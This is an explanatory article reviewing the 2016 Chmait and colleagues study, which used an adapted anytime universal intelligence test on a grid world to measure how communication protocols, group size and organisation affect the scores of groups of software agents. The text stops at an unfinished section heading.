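# Measuring the collective intelligence of artificial agents: the 2016 study by Chmait and colleagues

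## What is a universal intelligence test?

A universal intelligence test scores any kind of agent, whether a person, an animal or a computer program, on the same tasks and scale. In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) gave a test derived from this idea to groups of simple software agents. They wanted to know whether a group does better than its members do alone, and what determines the size of the difference.

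In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Every agent in the 2016 study is a program. Agents that share information or influence each other during the test form a collective, and the baseline is the same agents working without contact, called isolated agents. Comparing the two fairly requires a score that depends only on what an agent achieves, not on how it works inside. Chmait and colleagues found such a score in earlier research on single agents, which began with a mathematical definition of intelligence that nobody could use as a test.

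### Agents, environments and rewards

The test treats every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment, the world the agent acts in. At each step the environment returns a reward and an observation, and the agent responds with an action, which may affect later rewards and observations. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give the example of a chimpanzee with three buttons and a ball in one of three cells. Pressing the button that matches the ball's cell earns a banana, and pressing another earns nothing. The chimpanzee isn't told this rule and has to work it out from the rewards.

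In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took this arrangement from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. A tester cannot explain a task in words to a dog, or to most programs, but can reward either for getting something right. They concede that this makes a low score ambiguous, because the agent may have been unable to do the task or may never have found out what the task was.

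This setup allows any kind of agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say in a footnote that the agent could be a society, colony or swarm as well as an individual.

### Legg and Hutter's definition

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they took the widest range they could, every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter gave more weight to the simpler ones.

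Their yardstick for simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. Take 1010101010101010. A program can print it by repeating "10" eight times. At sixteen characters the saving is slight, but a program for a trillion zeros is hardly any longer, while a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. An environment is also something a program can generate, so it has a complexity too, K(µ), where µ stands for the environment. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

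Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(µ)) × V(π, µ), summed over all computable environments µ.

V(π, µ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment µ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, which keeps the sum finite. The weight 2^(−K(µ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment of complexity 3 has weight 1/8 and one of complexity 10 has weight 1/1,024. The summation sign represents the "wide range" of environments.

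IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low under this definition, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and it can do nothing in the others. It scores lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation.

The weighting is meant to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider the preference for 10 part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the formula.

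### Why nobody can administer it

Legg and Hutter said explicitly that they had written a definition, not a practical test. The formula contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the agent's steps in each environment. K is also uncomputable, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every string.

The measure also depends on the choice of reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Switching languages changes K by no more than a fixed amount, because each language can emulate the other. That amount hardly matters for long programs, but short ones carry nearly all the weight, and for them it can change which environments dominate. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a machine resembling Lisp would favour environments with compact descriptions in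 terms of lists, and that a designer could raise an agent's score fastest by making it good at those.

The weights also cause a problem, because most of an agent's score would come from environments with almost nothing to learn. By Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's rough count, the 16 or so environments of complexity 4 or less carry about 95% of the total weight. The halving rule gives a similar figure, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 is about 0.94. Slides for the same paper (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) assign 0.996 of the weight to 256 environments of complexity 8 or less. Many of these simple environments would not distinguish between agents, because a program that always returns the same observation and reward is very short.

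Bill Hibbard had proposed dropping the easy environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that there is no obvious cutoff and that weak agents need easy tasks to score at all. A high K also doesn't guarantee difficulty. In some environments, one particular sequence of n two-way choices might lead to an intricate region while every other sequence leads somewhere trivial. Such an environment has a high K, but with n = 10 an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the intricate region on each attempt, so the environment looks simple to nearly every agent.

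### From a definition to a score

Sampling is the obvious way to deal with infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness generated random programs in a language of eight symbols, plus one they added for random behaviour, and ran agents in the environments these programs produced. Each extra bit in a program's length halves the chance of drawing it, so the sample already reflects the weighting and there is no need to compute K.

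Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also used "universal" in a different sense. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) explain in *On the universality of cognitive tests* that earlier authors often used the word with universal Turing machines or universal probability distributions in mind, whereas the 2010 test was meant to be universal in the everyday sense of a test for all subjects. The task stays the same for every subject, and the tester adapts only the interface.

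They replace K with a computable measure, Ktmax, which adds the length of the environment's program to the logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond at any of its first n steps. An environment that responds slowly therefore counts as complex, and the sample will seldom include it.

They also require environments to be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the agent must have at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within n steps. The agent can still make irreversible mistakes, such as going through the wrong door and never getting back, as long as its later choices still affect its rewards.

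With these repairs the 2010 paper arrives at a score that somebody could actually compute, its Definition 10:

Υ = (1/m) × Σ V(π, µ, n), summed over a sample of m environments.

V(π, µ, n) is the reward the agent collects in n steps. The tester fixes m and n beforehand, draws the environments at random with simpler ones more likely, and averages the results. But rewards in Definition 10 are still never negative, so even an agent acting at random collects more reward the longer the test runs. The score can therefore rank agents that took the same test, but it means little by itself. Dividing by the number of steps would not help as long as Legg and Hutter's cap applies, because the total never exceeds 1 and the average per step would shrink towards zero as the test got longer.

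The paper therefore drops the cap and lets rewards run from −1 to 1. It also requires environments to be balanced, so that a random agent averages zero in the long run. In one example, a robot has three buttons and three cells, two of which hold a white and a black ball. Pressing the button under the white ball gives 1, the one under the black ball gives −1, and the one under the empty cell gives 0. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, while one that always presses the second, or always the third, averages −1/4. A robot that presses at random gets the mean of these three scores, which is zero. A positive score now means better than chance, and the tester can average rewards over steps without the result necessarily shrinking to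 zero.

### The anytime test

Testers must also decide how many environments to use and how long to spend in each. A capable agent needs a few complex environments and plenty of time in them, while a weak agent needs many simple environments and less time. If testers chose these settings to suit each subject, they could not compare the results. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe borrowed the solution from computerised adaptive testing in psychology, where the next question depends on how the examinee did on the last. Their test uses the complexity measure to set difficulty, whereas psychologists use the results of earlier examinees.

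The anytime universal intelligence test, Definition 18 in the paper, runs as follows:

1. Set the complexity level ξ to 1, the time allowance τ to one microsecond and the running total to zero.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment with complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ that the agent has not met before. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
3. Let the agent act there until τ runs out, and add its average reward to the total.
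4. Replace ξ with ξ + ξ × reward / 2.
5. Lengthen τ by half and go back to step 2.

The test is called "anytime" because the tester may stop it at any moment. The score is the total divided by the number of environments used so far, and it becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

Suppose the level is 4 and the agent earns an average reward of 0.5. The new level is 4 + 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 5, and the next environment will have a complexity between 4 and 5. An average reward of −0.5 would have lowered the level to 3. An agent that averages zero stays at the same level until it has used up the environments there.

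The time allowed per round grows whatever the agent does. A person cannot act within a microsecond and so scores zero in the early rounds, but the allowance reaches a second after only about 34 rounds, which together last about two seconds. Those zeros still count in the average, so they lower a slow agent's score, more in a short test than in a long one. The paper also has a variant (Definition 19) that counts steps instead of seconds, for testers who would rather leave speed out.

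Some details of the test are meant to prevent cheating. If any negative reward sent an agent back to easier environments, it could do well on simple tasks, narrowly fail the next one and return to collect more easy rewards. Because the change in level is proportional to the reward, an agent must average a reward of −0.4 to drop from level 5 to level 4, and that average counts towards its score. The ban on repeats keeps an agent from succeeding by memorisation. An agent could also act at random until it got lucky, then stop to protect its average. To prevent this, the authors propose an average that leaves out more of the latest rewards the longer the agent sits idle. If its last action came halfway through the allotted time, only the first half of its rewards count.

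The algorithm returns a plain average of rewards. This average does not include the level the agent reached, although the authors suggest looking at that level as extra information. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later described the result as an aggregation of how far an agent can get in complexity and speed, which fits ξ and τ better than it fits the average.

The 2010 paper is theoretical and reports no trials. The trials came from the wider anYnt project, which ran from September 2009 to December 2011, according to its page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*. Its members included Dowe and Javier Insa-Cabrera, who both later co-authored the 2016 study. The team gave humans and a standard learning algorithm the same exercises, and the humans did not clearly outperform the algorithm. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". They listed several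 possible reasons, including that its patterns were not very complex, that it contained no social behaviour, and that, unlike the original proposal, it was not adaptive. Legg and Veness raised the more basic objection that the test was far from the definition it was meant to approximate, because its environments were small worlds of three, six or nine states rather than samples from a general-purpose programming language.

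The 2016 study also lacks the adaptive part. Chmait and colleagues say they use the anytime test, and their grid world, Λ* (Lambda Star), is derived from one of its environment classes. But they describe the score they report as an extension of Definition 10 to groups, with rewards that can now be negative. They test every agent and every collective on a range of complexities fixed in advance, for a fixed number of steps, and the tasks do not get harder when a group does well.

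## How did the researchers test groups of agents?

Chmait and colleagues placed their agents on a grid where two objects, Good and Evil, keep moving. An agent earns reward by being near Good and loses it by being near Evil. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Collective Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems*, which describes the same experiments at greater length, Chmait (2017) likens the task to searching for a moving target while avoiding injury. Isolated agents and collectives face the same task and differ only in the information available to each agent.

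### The Λ* grid

The grid's edges wrap around, so an agent that moves off one side reappears on the opposite side. At each iteration, an agent can stay where it is or move to any of the eight cells around it. It sees those nine cells and the reward each one offers at that moment.

An iteration goes like this:

1. The environment shows each agent its nine cells.
2. The agents exchange information, if their group has a way of doing so, and make their moves. Good and Evil take the next step in their own patterns.
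3. The environment gives each agent a reward that depends on how far it now is from Good and Evil.

Good contributes 1/(d + 1) to an agent's reward if d, the agent's distance from it in cells, is below 2, and nothing otherwise. Evil follows the same rule with a minus sign, and the agent's reward is the sum of the two. An agent on Good's cell gets 1/(0 + 1) = 1 from Good, and an agent one cell away gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. An agent one cell from both Good and Evil gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

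Chmait and colleagues do not say how they measured diagonal distance. If a diagonal step counts as one cell, an agent diagonally next to Good earns 0.5. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, whose 2010 grid was the model for Λ*, used straight-line distance, which would make the step about 1.41 cells long and the reward about 0.41.

Their grid was 9-by-9, and agents could not move diagonally. It also had no cut-off, so Good and Evil affected the reward in every cell, and an agent could in principle notice from far away that it was getting closer. Chmait added the cut-off to match the agents' short sight. The cut-off makes searching a much larger part of the task, because Good brings reward only to its own cell and those around it. That is at most 9 cells, or 9% of a 10-by-10 grid and 1% of a 30-by-30 grid.

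Since Good moves in the same iteration as the agents, an agent that steps onto Good's cell will often find that Good has just left, and earn 0.5 instead of 1. To earn the full reward from a moving Good, an agent has to go where Good will be next, so it must know or guess Good's pattern.

Any number of agents can occupy the same cell, and one agent's reward doesn't reduce another's. Ten agents could all share Good's cell and earn 1 each. The only restriction is that Good and Evil cannot share a cell. If both are about to enter the same one, one of them, chosen at random, moves and the other stays where it was.

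### Two kinds of difficulty

The researchers measure the complexity of the movement patterns separately from the size of the space to search. Chmait notes that one could combine the two into a single measure, but keeping them separate lets an experimenter change one while holding the other constant.

The complexity of the patterns, K(µ), takes over the role of Kolmogorov complexity in the earlier definitions. Chmait's example is a 5-by-5 grid with the cells numbered from 1 to 25, row by row. Good goes round a loop through cells 7, 3, 4, 9 and 8, and over 20 iterations its path is

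7 3 4 9 8 7 3 4 9 8 7 3 4 9 8 7 3 4 9 8.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the researchers use Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from 1976 related to file compression. It counts the pieces needed to build the sequence from left to right, when each piece may copy from what came before. In the example, the first five cells are all new and the rest is one copy, which makes six pieces. If Good never moved, there would be one new cell and one copy, so the complexity would be 2, the lowest value in the study.

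The repeating part of a pattern can last from one step to half the episode. In an episode of 50 iterations, the longest pattern has 25 steps and occurs twice. Good and Evil follow different patterns of equal complexity, which Chmait says keeps the rewards balanced.

The other measure, search-space uncertainty or H(µ), is the number of bits needed to say where Good and Evil are when an agent knows nothing about their positions. An m-by-n grid has mn cells. Good can be in any of them and Evil in any of the others, so

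H(µ) = log₂(mn × (mn − 1)).

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible arrangements. H(µ) depends only on the size of the grid and measures the uncertainty at the start of an episode, before any agent has seen anything.

Chmait and colleagues report their main results at five values of H(µ) and do not give the grid sizes. The values fit square grids, provided the authors cut the figures off after one decimal instead of rounding them:

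| Side of grid | Cells | Arrangements of Good and Evil | H(µ) from the formula | H(µ) in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9,900 | 13.27 | 13.2 |
| 15 | 225 | 50,400 | 15.62 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 400 | 159,600 | 17.28 | 17.2 |
| 25 | 625 | 390,000 | 18.57 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 900 | 809,100 | 19.63 | 19.6 |

The largest grid has nine times as many cells as the smallest and about 82 times as many arrangements, which corresponds to an increase from 13.2 to 19.6 bits.

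### The group's score

A group's score for one episode is the average reward per agent per iteration:

R = (sum of all members' rewards over all iterations) / (n × ϑ),

where n is the number of agents and ϑ the number of iterations. Suppose two agents play for three iterations. One earns 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other earns 0, 0 and −0.5. Their rewards add up to 1, so the group scores 1/6, or about 0.17.

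The final score, which lies between −1 and 1, is the average of R over many episodes. The grids all have the same H(µ), but the K(µ) of their patterns varies. Every episode has the same weight, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula would have given nearly all the weight to the simplest patterns.

In an earlier technical report, *Measuring Universal Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems Using the Anytime Intelligence Test*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) had also scored groups per agent. Scoring this way makes groups of different sizes comparable, since a larger group does not score higher just because more agents are collecting rewards. It also means that one member's discovery adds little to the group's score unless the others benefit. For example, if one agent in ten stays on Good throughout and the other nine find nothing, the group scores only 0.1.

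### The agents

The study uses five types of agent, two of which serve as reference points. The random agent picks one of the nine actions at random every time and marks the lower end of the scale, at about zero. The oracle agent marks the upper end. It has access to Good's future moves and heads for the cell where Good will be next. If Good keeps moving away in one direction, the oracle would never catch it by following at the same speed, so it goes the other way and meets Good across the wrapped edge of the grid.

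The local search agent moves to whichever visible cell offers the highest reward, or moves at random if all nine offer the same. It has no memory and learns nothing about the pattern, so it wanders until a higher reward appears nearby and then tries to stay close to it.

The remaining two types, Q-learning and Sarsa, are standard methods from reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a Q-table, which lists an estimate of how good each action is in each state. Here a state is a cell combined with an iteration number. The iteration number matters because Good follows a fixed path, so the best move from a given cell at iteration 17 may be a bad one at iteration 18. A 10-by-10 grid and 50 iterations give 5,000 states, and with nine actions per state the table has 45,000 entries.

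After each move in training, the agent adjusts one entry:

new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward + 0.3 × best value in the next state − old value).

The first 0.3 is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The second is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The researchers chose both by tuning a single agent.

All entries start at 2, which is more than any reward an agent can receive. Suppose an agent tries an action for the first time, earns 0.5 and arrives in a state it has never visited. The entry becomes 2 + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.6 − 2) = 1.73. Even with a reward of 1, it would be only 1.88. The entries for the untried actions are still 2, so the next time the agent is in the first state, it picks one of those. It therefore tries all nine actions there before repeating any. Chmait writes that the starting value is high to keep the values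 positive, and adds that it might encourage exploration.

Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, while Sarsa normally uses the action the agent would actually take, which may be exploratory. In Chmait's printed procedure, the Sarsa agent always takes the action with the highest value. Both methods then make the same update, yet the paper reports different scores for them. The printed procedures do not explain the difference, though the program may contain details they leave out.

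Both kinds of learner train for 100 rounds before each episode. During the scored iterations, they stop updating their tables and use what they have learned. Local search agents get no training.

### How group members share information

Local search agents can work together in four ways. The one closest to insect behaviour is stigmergy, in which agents communicate indirectly through marks left in the environment, as termites do when they build. The marks are false rewards. Each agent adds the highest and lowest rewards it can see, multiplies the sum by a factor between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the rewards shown in all nine of its cells. Agents use these altered rewards to choose their moves, but the false rewards never count towards the score.

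With a factor of 0.5, an agent next to Good and out of range of Evil sees a highest reward of 1 and a lowest of 0, so it raises all nine cells by 0.5. This does not change its own preferences, because every cell goes up by the same amount, but it gives another agent that sees only some of these cells a reason to move towards them. An agent next to Evil and out of range of Good sees a highest reward of 0 and a lowest of −1, so it lowers its cells by 0.5, which discourages other agents from moving there. The signal reaches only agents within two cells, because the views of agents farther apart don't overlap. The marks also return to zero at the start of every iteration, so they cannot build up into a trail.

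The auction works across the whole grid. At every iteration, each agent bids the highest reward it can see, and the highest bidder becomes the leader. The leader chooses the most rewarding cell in its view, and all the other agents head for that cell. Agents cannot bluff or run out of money, so the auction identifies the agent that sees the highest reward. If several agents tie, the last one to bid wins. As printed, the procedure appoints a leader even when no agent sees any reward, and the whole group then heads for an arbitrary cell near the last bidder.

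To test imitation, the researchers add an oracle agent, which already knows where Good is going, to the grid but leave its rewards out of the score. When a local search agent can see the oracle, it follows the oracle into the same cell. Otherwise, it searches as usual. The members don't communicate with each other, so all the extra information comes from the oracle.

The fourth method is pooled observations, which Chmait and colleagues call "wisdom of the crowd". All members combine what they see into one shared view, averaging the rewards where their views overlap, and each then chooses its best action based on that view. In the auction, the group learns about only one promising cell, but here every member knows everything the group has seen, including where Evil is if anyone has seen it. Ten agents can see at most 90 cells between them, which is nearly all of a 10-by-10 grid but only a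 tenth of a 30-by-30 grid.

The researchers also call the learning agents' method "wisdom of the crowd", although it works differently. All members of a Q-learning or Sarsa group read and update one shared Q-table, so each agent can use what the others have learned elsewhere in the grid. They share information only during training. Once the scored iterations begin, the table no longer changes, and each agent looks up its next move in it.

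### The standard set-up

In the main experiments, each group has ten agents. Each experiment consists of 1,000 episodes of 50 iterations, so a single score averages half a million individual rewards. K(µ) varies from 2 to 23 between episodes, while the grid size stays fixed within an experiment.

The agents started every episode in new random positions, so that a lucky arrangement could not decide the result. When the researchers repeated identical experiments, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.001, so a gap of 0.01 between two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chmait notes that larger grids may need more than 1,000 episodes, because the reliability of the scores depends on grid size.

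The team released the C++ code for the test and the scripts for running the experiments. Users can set the number of episodes and iterations, the size of the grid and the number of agents. They can also write new types of agent and change how far an agent sees, which in the 2016 study was always one cell in each direction.

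## What made groups score higher or lower?

In the main experiments, every kind of group outscored the same agents working alone on every grid, by about 11% to almost 400%. The advantage depended mostly on how hard Good was to find and how far information about it spread once an agent had found it. However, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that teams of language-model agents performed anywhere from 80.8% better to 70.0% worse than a single agent, depending on the task and the team's structure.

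Chmait and colleagues report these scores for groups of ten after 50 iterations:

| Agents | 10-by-10 grid (13.2 bits) | 30-by-30 grid (19.6 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Local search, isolated | 0.3365 | 0.0423 |
| Local search, stigmergy | 0.4025 | 0.0579 |
| Local search, auction | 0.3744 | 0.1438 |
| Local search, imitation | 0.5729 | 0.0731 |
| Local search, pooled observations | 0.3828 | 0.2110 |
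| Q-learning, isolated | 0.2516 | 0.0207 |
| Q-learning, shared Q-table | 0.4030 | 0.0309 |
| Sarsa, isolated | 0.2708 | 0.0228 |
| Sarsa, shared Q-table | 0.4511 | 0.0348 |
| Oracle | 0.8207 | 0.7059 |

The random agent's scores are all within 0.001 of zero. On the larger grid, the oracle's score drops by only about a seventh, because it doesn't have to search and only has farther to travel. An isolated local search agent's score drops by seven-eighths, so most of its difficulty must come from finding Good.

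### Finding Good on larger grids

To compare groups across grids, the authors divide a group's score by the score of the same agents in isolation. This effectiveness ratio, θ, is 2 if the group scores twice as much. The paper shows θ only as curves, but the published scores are enough to calculate it:

| Group | 13.2 bits | 15.6 bits | 17.2 bits | 18.5 bits | 19.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
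| Pooled observations | 1.14 | 2.05 | 3.33 | 4.52 | 4.99 |
| Auction | 1.11 | 1.68 | 2.29 | 2.99 | 3.40 |
| Imitation | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.73 |
| Stigmergy | 1.20 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| Q-learning, shared Q-table | 1.60 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.49 |
| Sarsa, shared Q-table | 1.67 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 1.83 | 1.53 |

Pooling raises the score by only 14% on the smallest grid but multiplies it by five on the largest. The ratio somewhat overstates the benefit on large grids, because isolated agents score close to zero there. The largest absolute gain is 0.22, on the 20-by-20 grid (17.2 bits), compared with 0.17 on the 30-by-30 grid and 0.05 on the 10-by-10 grid.

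A calculation that is not in the paper helps explain the pattern. On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent in a random position has a 9% chance of having Good among its nine visible cells. With ten such agents, the chance that at least one sees Good is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. On a 30-by-30 grid, the chances are 1% for one agent and about 10% for ten. Agents can also detect Good from slightly farther away, because the cells around it show a reward too. Including this raises the chances for ten agents to about 94% on the smaller grid and 25% on the larger one.

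Good moves at most one cell at a time, so an agent that has found it can usually keep it in view. On the small grid, an isolated agent will probably find Good within 50 iterations, so sharing saves it only some time. On the large grid, an isolated agent may spend the whole episode searching. But if one member of a pooling group finds Good, the other nine immediately know where it is, and no cell is more than 15 moves away. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit in groups of language-model agents, which beat independent agents using the same amount of computation when members shared facts that no other member had.

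In an auction, the whole group also learns Good's position, yet on large grids auctions score well below pooling. Chmait and colleagues do not explain the gap. It probably arises because the auction gathers the whole group in one place even before any agent has found anything, and ten agents crowded together see little more than one does.

Stigmergy works only at short range, so it helps little when a group is scattered over a large grid. But on the smallest grid it beats both pooling and auctions, although it conveys far less information. Chmait and colleagues do not explain why.

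### Following an expert

Imitating the oracle gives by far the best group score on the 10-by-10 grid. On the 15-by-15 grid (15.6 bits), it scores about the same as auctions (0.2880 against 0.2842) and lower than pooling (0.3475). On the larger grids it scores far lower than both, even though the oracle still scores above 0.7. Chmait and colleagues conclude that relying on the best agent in a group does not guarantee the best performance.

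Each imitator has to find the oracle by itself before it can use the oracle's information, just as an isolated agent has to find Good. Once the oracle has caught up with Good, the two searches are nearly the same, which would explain why θ stays close to 1.7 on every grid. Following the oracle lets an agent collect more reward after it reaches the oracle, but does little to help it get there.

The result therefore reflects access to an expert more than the value of expertise. A group would probably have scored much higher if its oracle had told every member where Good was going, but the researchers did not test this.

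Chmait and colleagues compare their finding with Lu Hong and Scott Page's claim that diverse groups can outperform groups of the most able problem solvers, though they concede that the intuitions are different. The comparison is weak because a pooling group consists of ten identical agents, and the only mixed groups in these experiments are those with an oracle.

### Groups of learners

Groups with a shared Q-table gain most on mid-sized grids. Their θ peaks at about 1.9 for Q-learning and 2.0 for Sarsa, then falls to about 1.5 on the largest grid. Chmait and colleagues explain that learners do fairly well alone on small grids, while on large ones even ten learners cannot explore enough in the time they have. On the largest grid, the Sarsa group scores less than an isolated local search agent, which does not learn.

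Sarsa agents outscore Q-learning agents both alone and in groups, and Chmait and colleagues infer that a group's intelligence is correlated with that of its members. This pattern does not hold between learners and local search agents. On the smallest grid, an isolated local search agent outscores an isolated Sarsa agent by 0.3365 to 0.2708, but the Sarsa group outscores the pooling local search group by 0.4511 to 0.3828. A group's score seems to depend as much on what its members can share as on how well they perform alone.

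### Group size

The researchers also tested groups of 5 to 70 agents at 17.8 bits, which corresponds to a 22-by-22 grid. Most groups improved as they grew, but most of the gain came from the early additions. The calculation of what agents can see shows the same pattern. Going from 10 to 20 agents raises the chance that at least one agent can see Good at the start from 17% to 31%. Going from 60 to 70 raises it only from 68% to 73%, because the added agents are more likely to see cells that others already see.

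How much a group gained from extra members depended on its protocol. Auction groups gained more than groups using stigmergy. Pooling groups improved faster than auction groups, although the gap narrowed as groups grew large. Learning groups improved too, with Sarsa slightly ahead.

The scores of imitating groups hardly changed as the groups grew. They were higher than those of auction groups when both had five members, and lower when both had ten or more. Chmait and colleagues take this to mean that an expert matters most in a small group, and that the combined experience of many members eventually outweighs the benefit of having an expert. A simpler explanation is that imitators tell each other nothing, so adding more of them doesn't help the others and barely changes the average.

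### Time

Longer episodes should have a similar effect to smaller grids, because finding Good takes up a smaller share of the task. The researchers extended the episodes from 50 to 600 iterations, using the 20-by-20 grid for local search agents and the 10-by-10 grid for learners.

On the 20-by-20 grid, auction groups had their biggest lead over isolated agents early on, and the lead slowly shrank. Pooling was most useful before about iteration 300, when its score began to level off. The imitators' lead over isolated agents kept growing, and they overtook the auction groups after about 300 iterations. On the 10-by-10 grid, imitation beat auctions within 50 iterations.

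Isolated learners and learning groups both scored higher in longer episodes, and the gap between them stayed fairly steady. The agents do not learn during the scored iterations, so scores probably rose because the time spent walking to Good had less effect on an average over more iterations.

One of the paper's claims about time conflicts with its own scores. The authors write that on the 10-by-10 grid, local search groups using stigmergy, pooling or auctions outscored Sarsa groups up to iteration 50, but Sarsa groups scored higher at iteration 300. In the main results for the same grid and the same 50 iterations, however, the Sarsa group scored 0.4511 and the best of those three scored 0.4025. Only the imitating group scored higher than Sarsa, and it was not part of the comparison.

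Chmait's thesis repeats both the claim and the scores without explaining the conflict. The accompanying chart's scale ends at 0.45, just below the Sarsa group's score in the main results, so the chart may come from a run with different settings. Until somebody reruns the experiment, it is safer not to rely on this reversal.

Other evidence supports the wider point that rankings can depend on how long the agents have. *Understanding and Measuring Collective Intelligence Across Different Cognitive Systems*, Chmait's two-page summary from 2017, lists limited versus extended interaction time among the conditions that can change which group does better. The auction and imitation groups do change places, and the main scores agree with the text on this. After 50 iterations on the 20-by-20 grid, the auction group leads the imitation group by 0.2143 to 0.1666.

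### Starting beside Good

To separate the effect of pattern complexity from that of searching, the researchers started every agent next to Good. They tested groups of ten on the 10-by-10 grid for 50 iterations and sorted the movement patterns into easy (complexity 6 to 8), medium (9 to 13) and hard (14 to 19). The paper plots the results on a scale that begins at 0.45, whereas isolated local search agents starting from random positions average 0.3365 on this grid.

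With the search out of the way, local search groups lost their advantage. Stigmergy, auctions and pooling all did about as well as isolated agents. These protocols tell members where Good is, which is worth little to an agent that can already see it. (The comparison leaves out imitation.)

Learning groups still beat isolated learners, probably because a shared Q-table can also help an agent go where Good will be next. The groups' scores also fell less from easy to hard patterns than isolated learners' scores did, which Chmait and colleagues take as a sign that groups learn better.

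Every type of agent did worse on more complex patterns. Chmait and colleagues point out that random-looking patterns are harder to learn and predict. That can explain the learners' results, but not the drop among local search agents, which don't predict anything. The local search agents' scores also varied more with complexity than those of the learning groups. One possible explanation is that simple patterns contain more pauses, during which an agent on Good's cell earns the full reward, but the paper has no breakdown that would settle this.

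### How the group is organised

In the last set of experiments, the researchers varied which agents could share information with which others. They tested groups of 20 to 70 local search agents on the 20-by-20 grid for 50 iterations.

In a flat group, every agent shares its observations with every other, which has much the same effect as pooling. Flat groups scored highest, and their size made little difference within this range. Full connection has also done well in more recent work. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested 4 to 100 language-model agents that could message only their direct neighbours, and only the fully connected structure reached consensus consistently.

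The drawback of a flat group is the number of links it needs. A group of n agents needs n(n − 1)/2 links, so 40 agents need 780. Splitting them into four separate flat subgroups of ten, with 45 links each, lowers the total to 180. This reduction doesn't affect the score because the test doesn't penalize communication.

Subgroups did worse than a single flat group, but their scores improved and the gap narrowed as they grew. With 20 agents, each subgroup has only five, and the chance that at least one of them starts with Good in view is about 11%, compared with 37% for all 20 together. With 40 agents, each subgroup is as large as the pooling groups in the main experiments, which scored 0.3118 on this grid. Chmait and colleagues conclude that splitting up makes most sense for large groups, where the number of links becomes a bottleneck.

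The hierarchy is a binary tree in which information flows upwards. Before it moves, each agent receives observations from the two agents below it, which have already received observations from the agents below them. The agents at the bottom, the leaves, work alone. In a full tree of 31 agents, 16 are leaves, 8 can draw on only three agents' observations, including their own, and only the top agent can draw on all 31. The top agent scored far above the group's average, so a hierarchy would score much higher if the test counted only that agent. The leaves, more than half the group, lowered the average because they were in effect isolated agents, which score only 0.0936 on this grid.

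In autocratic groups, one agent controlled all the others and ignored what they observed. Whatever their size, these groups searched with only one agent's view of nine cells, and they scored about the same as isolated agents.

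## Does the score measure collective intelligence?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed the anytime test as a general measure of intelligence. Chmait and colleagues say they do not assume that their version is one, but they treat it as at least an accurate measure of how well agents do at search, compression and inductive inference (working out a rule from examples). They use "intelligence" to mean effectiveness on these tasks.

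The score works on this modest reading. A group with a higher score stays closer to Good or farther from Evil, and repeating an experiment gives nearly the same result. But in their conclusion, Chmait and colleagues write of general factors that shape intelligence across "different cognitive systems" and say their results reinforce earlier findings about human groups. Only programs took the 2016 test, so the scores alone are not enough to support these broader claims.

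### One kind of task

Every environment in the study is a grid with the same two objects and the same reward rule. Casadei's 2023 survey, *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, lists choosing a representative set of environments as one difficulty in measuring intelligence. A single family of grids is hardly representative. The study also gives every episode equal weight and a fixed length, and never adapts the difficulty to the group.

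These choices do make the scores easier to compare. An adaptive test would have given the better groups harder tasks, so a difference between two scores could have come from the tasks as well as the groups. The researchers kept the grid size fixed while varying the patterns, and compared ten agents in contact with the same ten in isolation, so they can attribute a difference to the contact. This is a good test of whether sharing helps these agents on this task, but it doesn't show whether sharing would help on another. Chmait lists the small number of abilities tested among the limitations in the thesis.

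Even among those abilities, the score depends most on search. The local search agents make no inferences, and sharing no longer helped them when they started next to Good.

### How much practice did the learners have?

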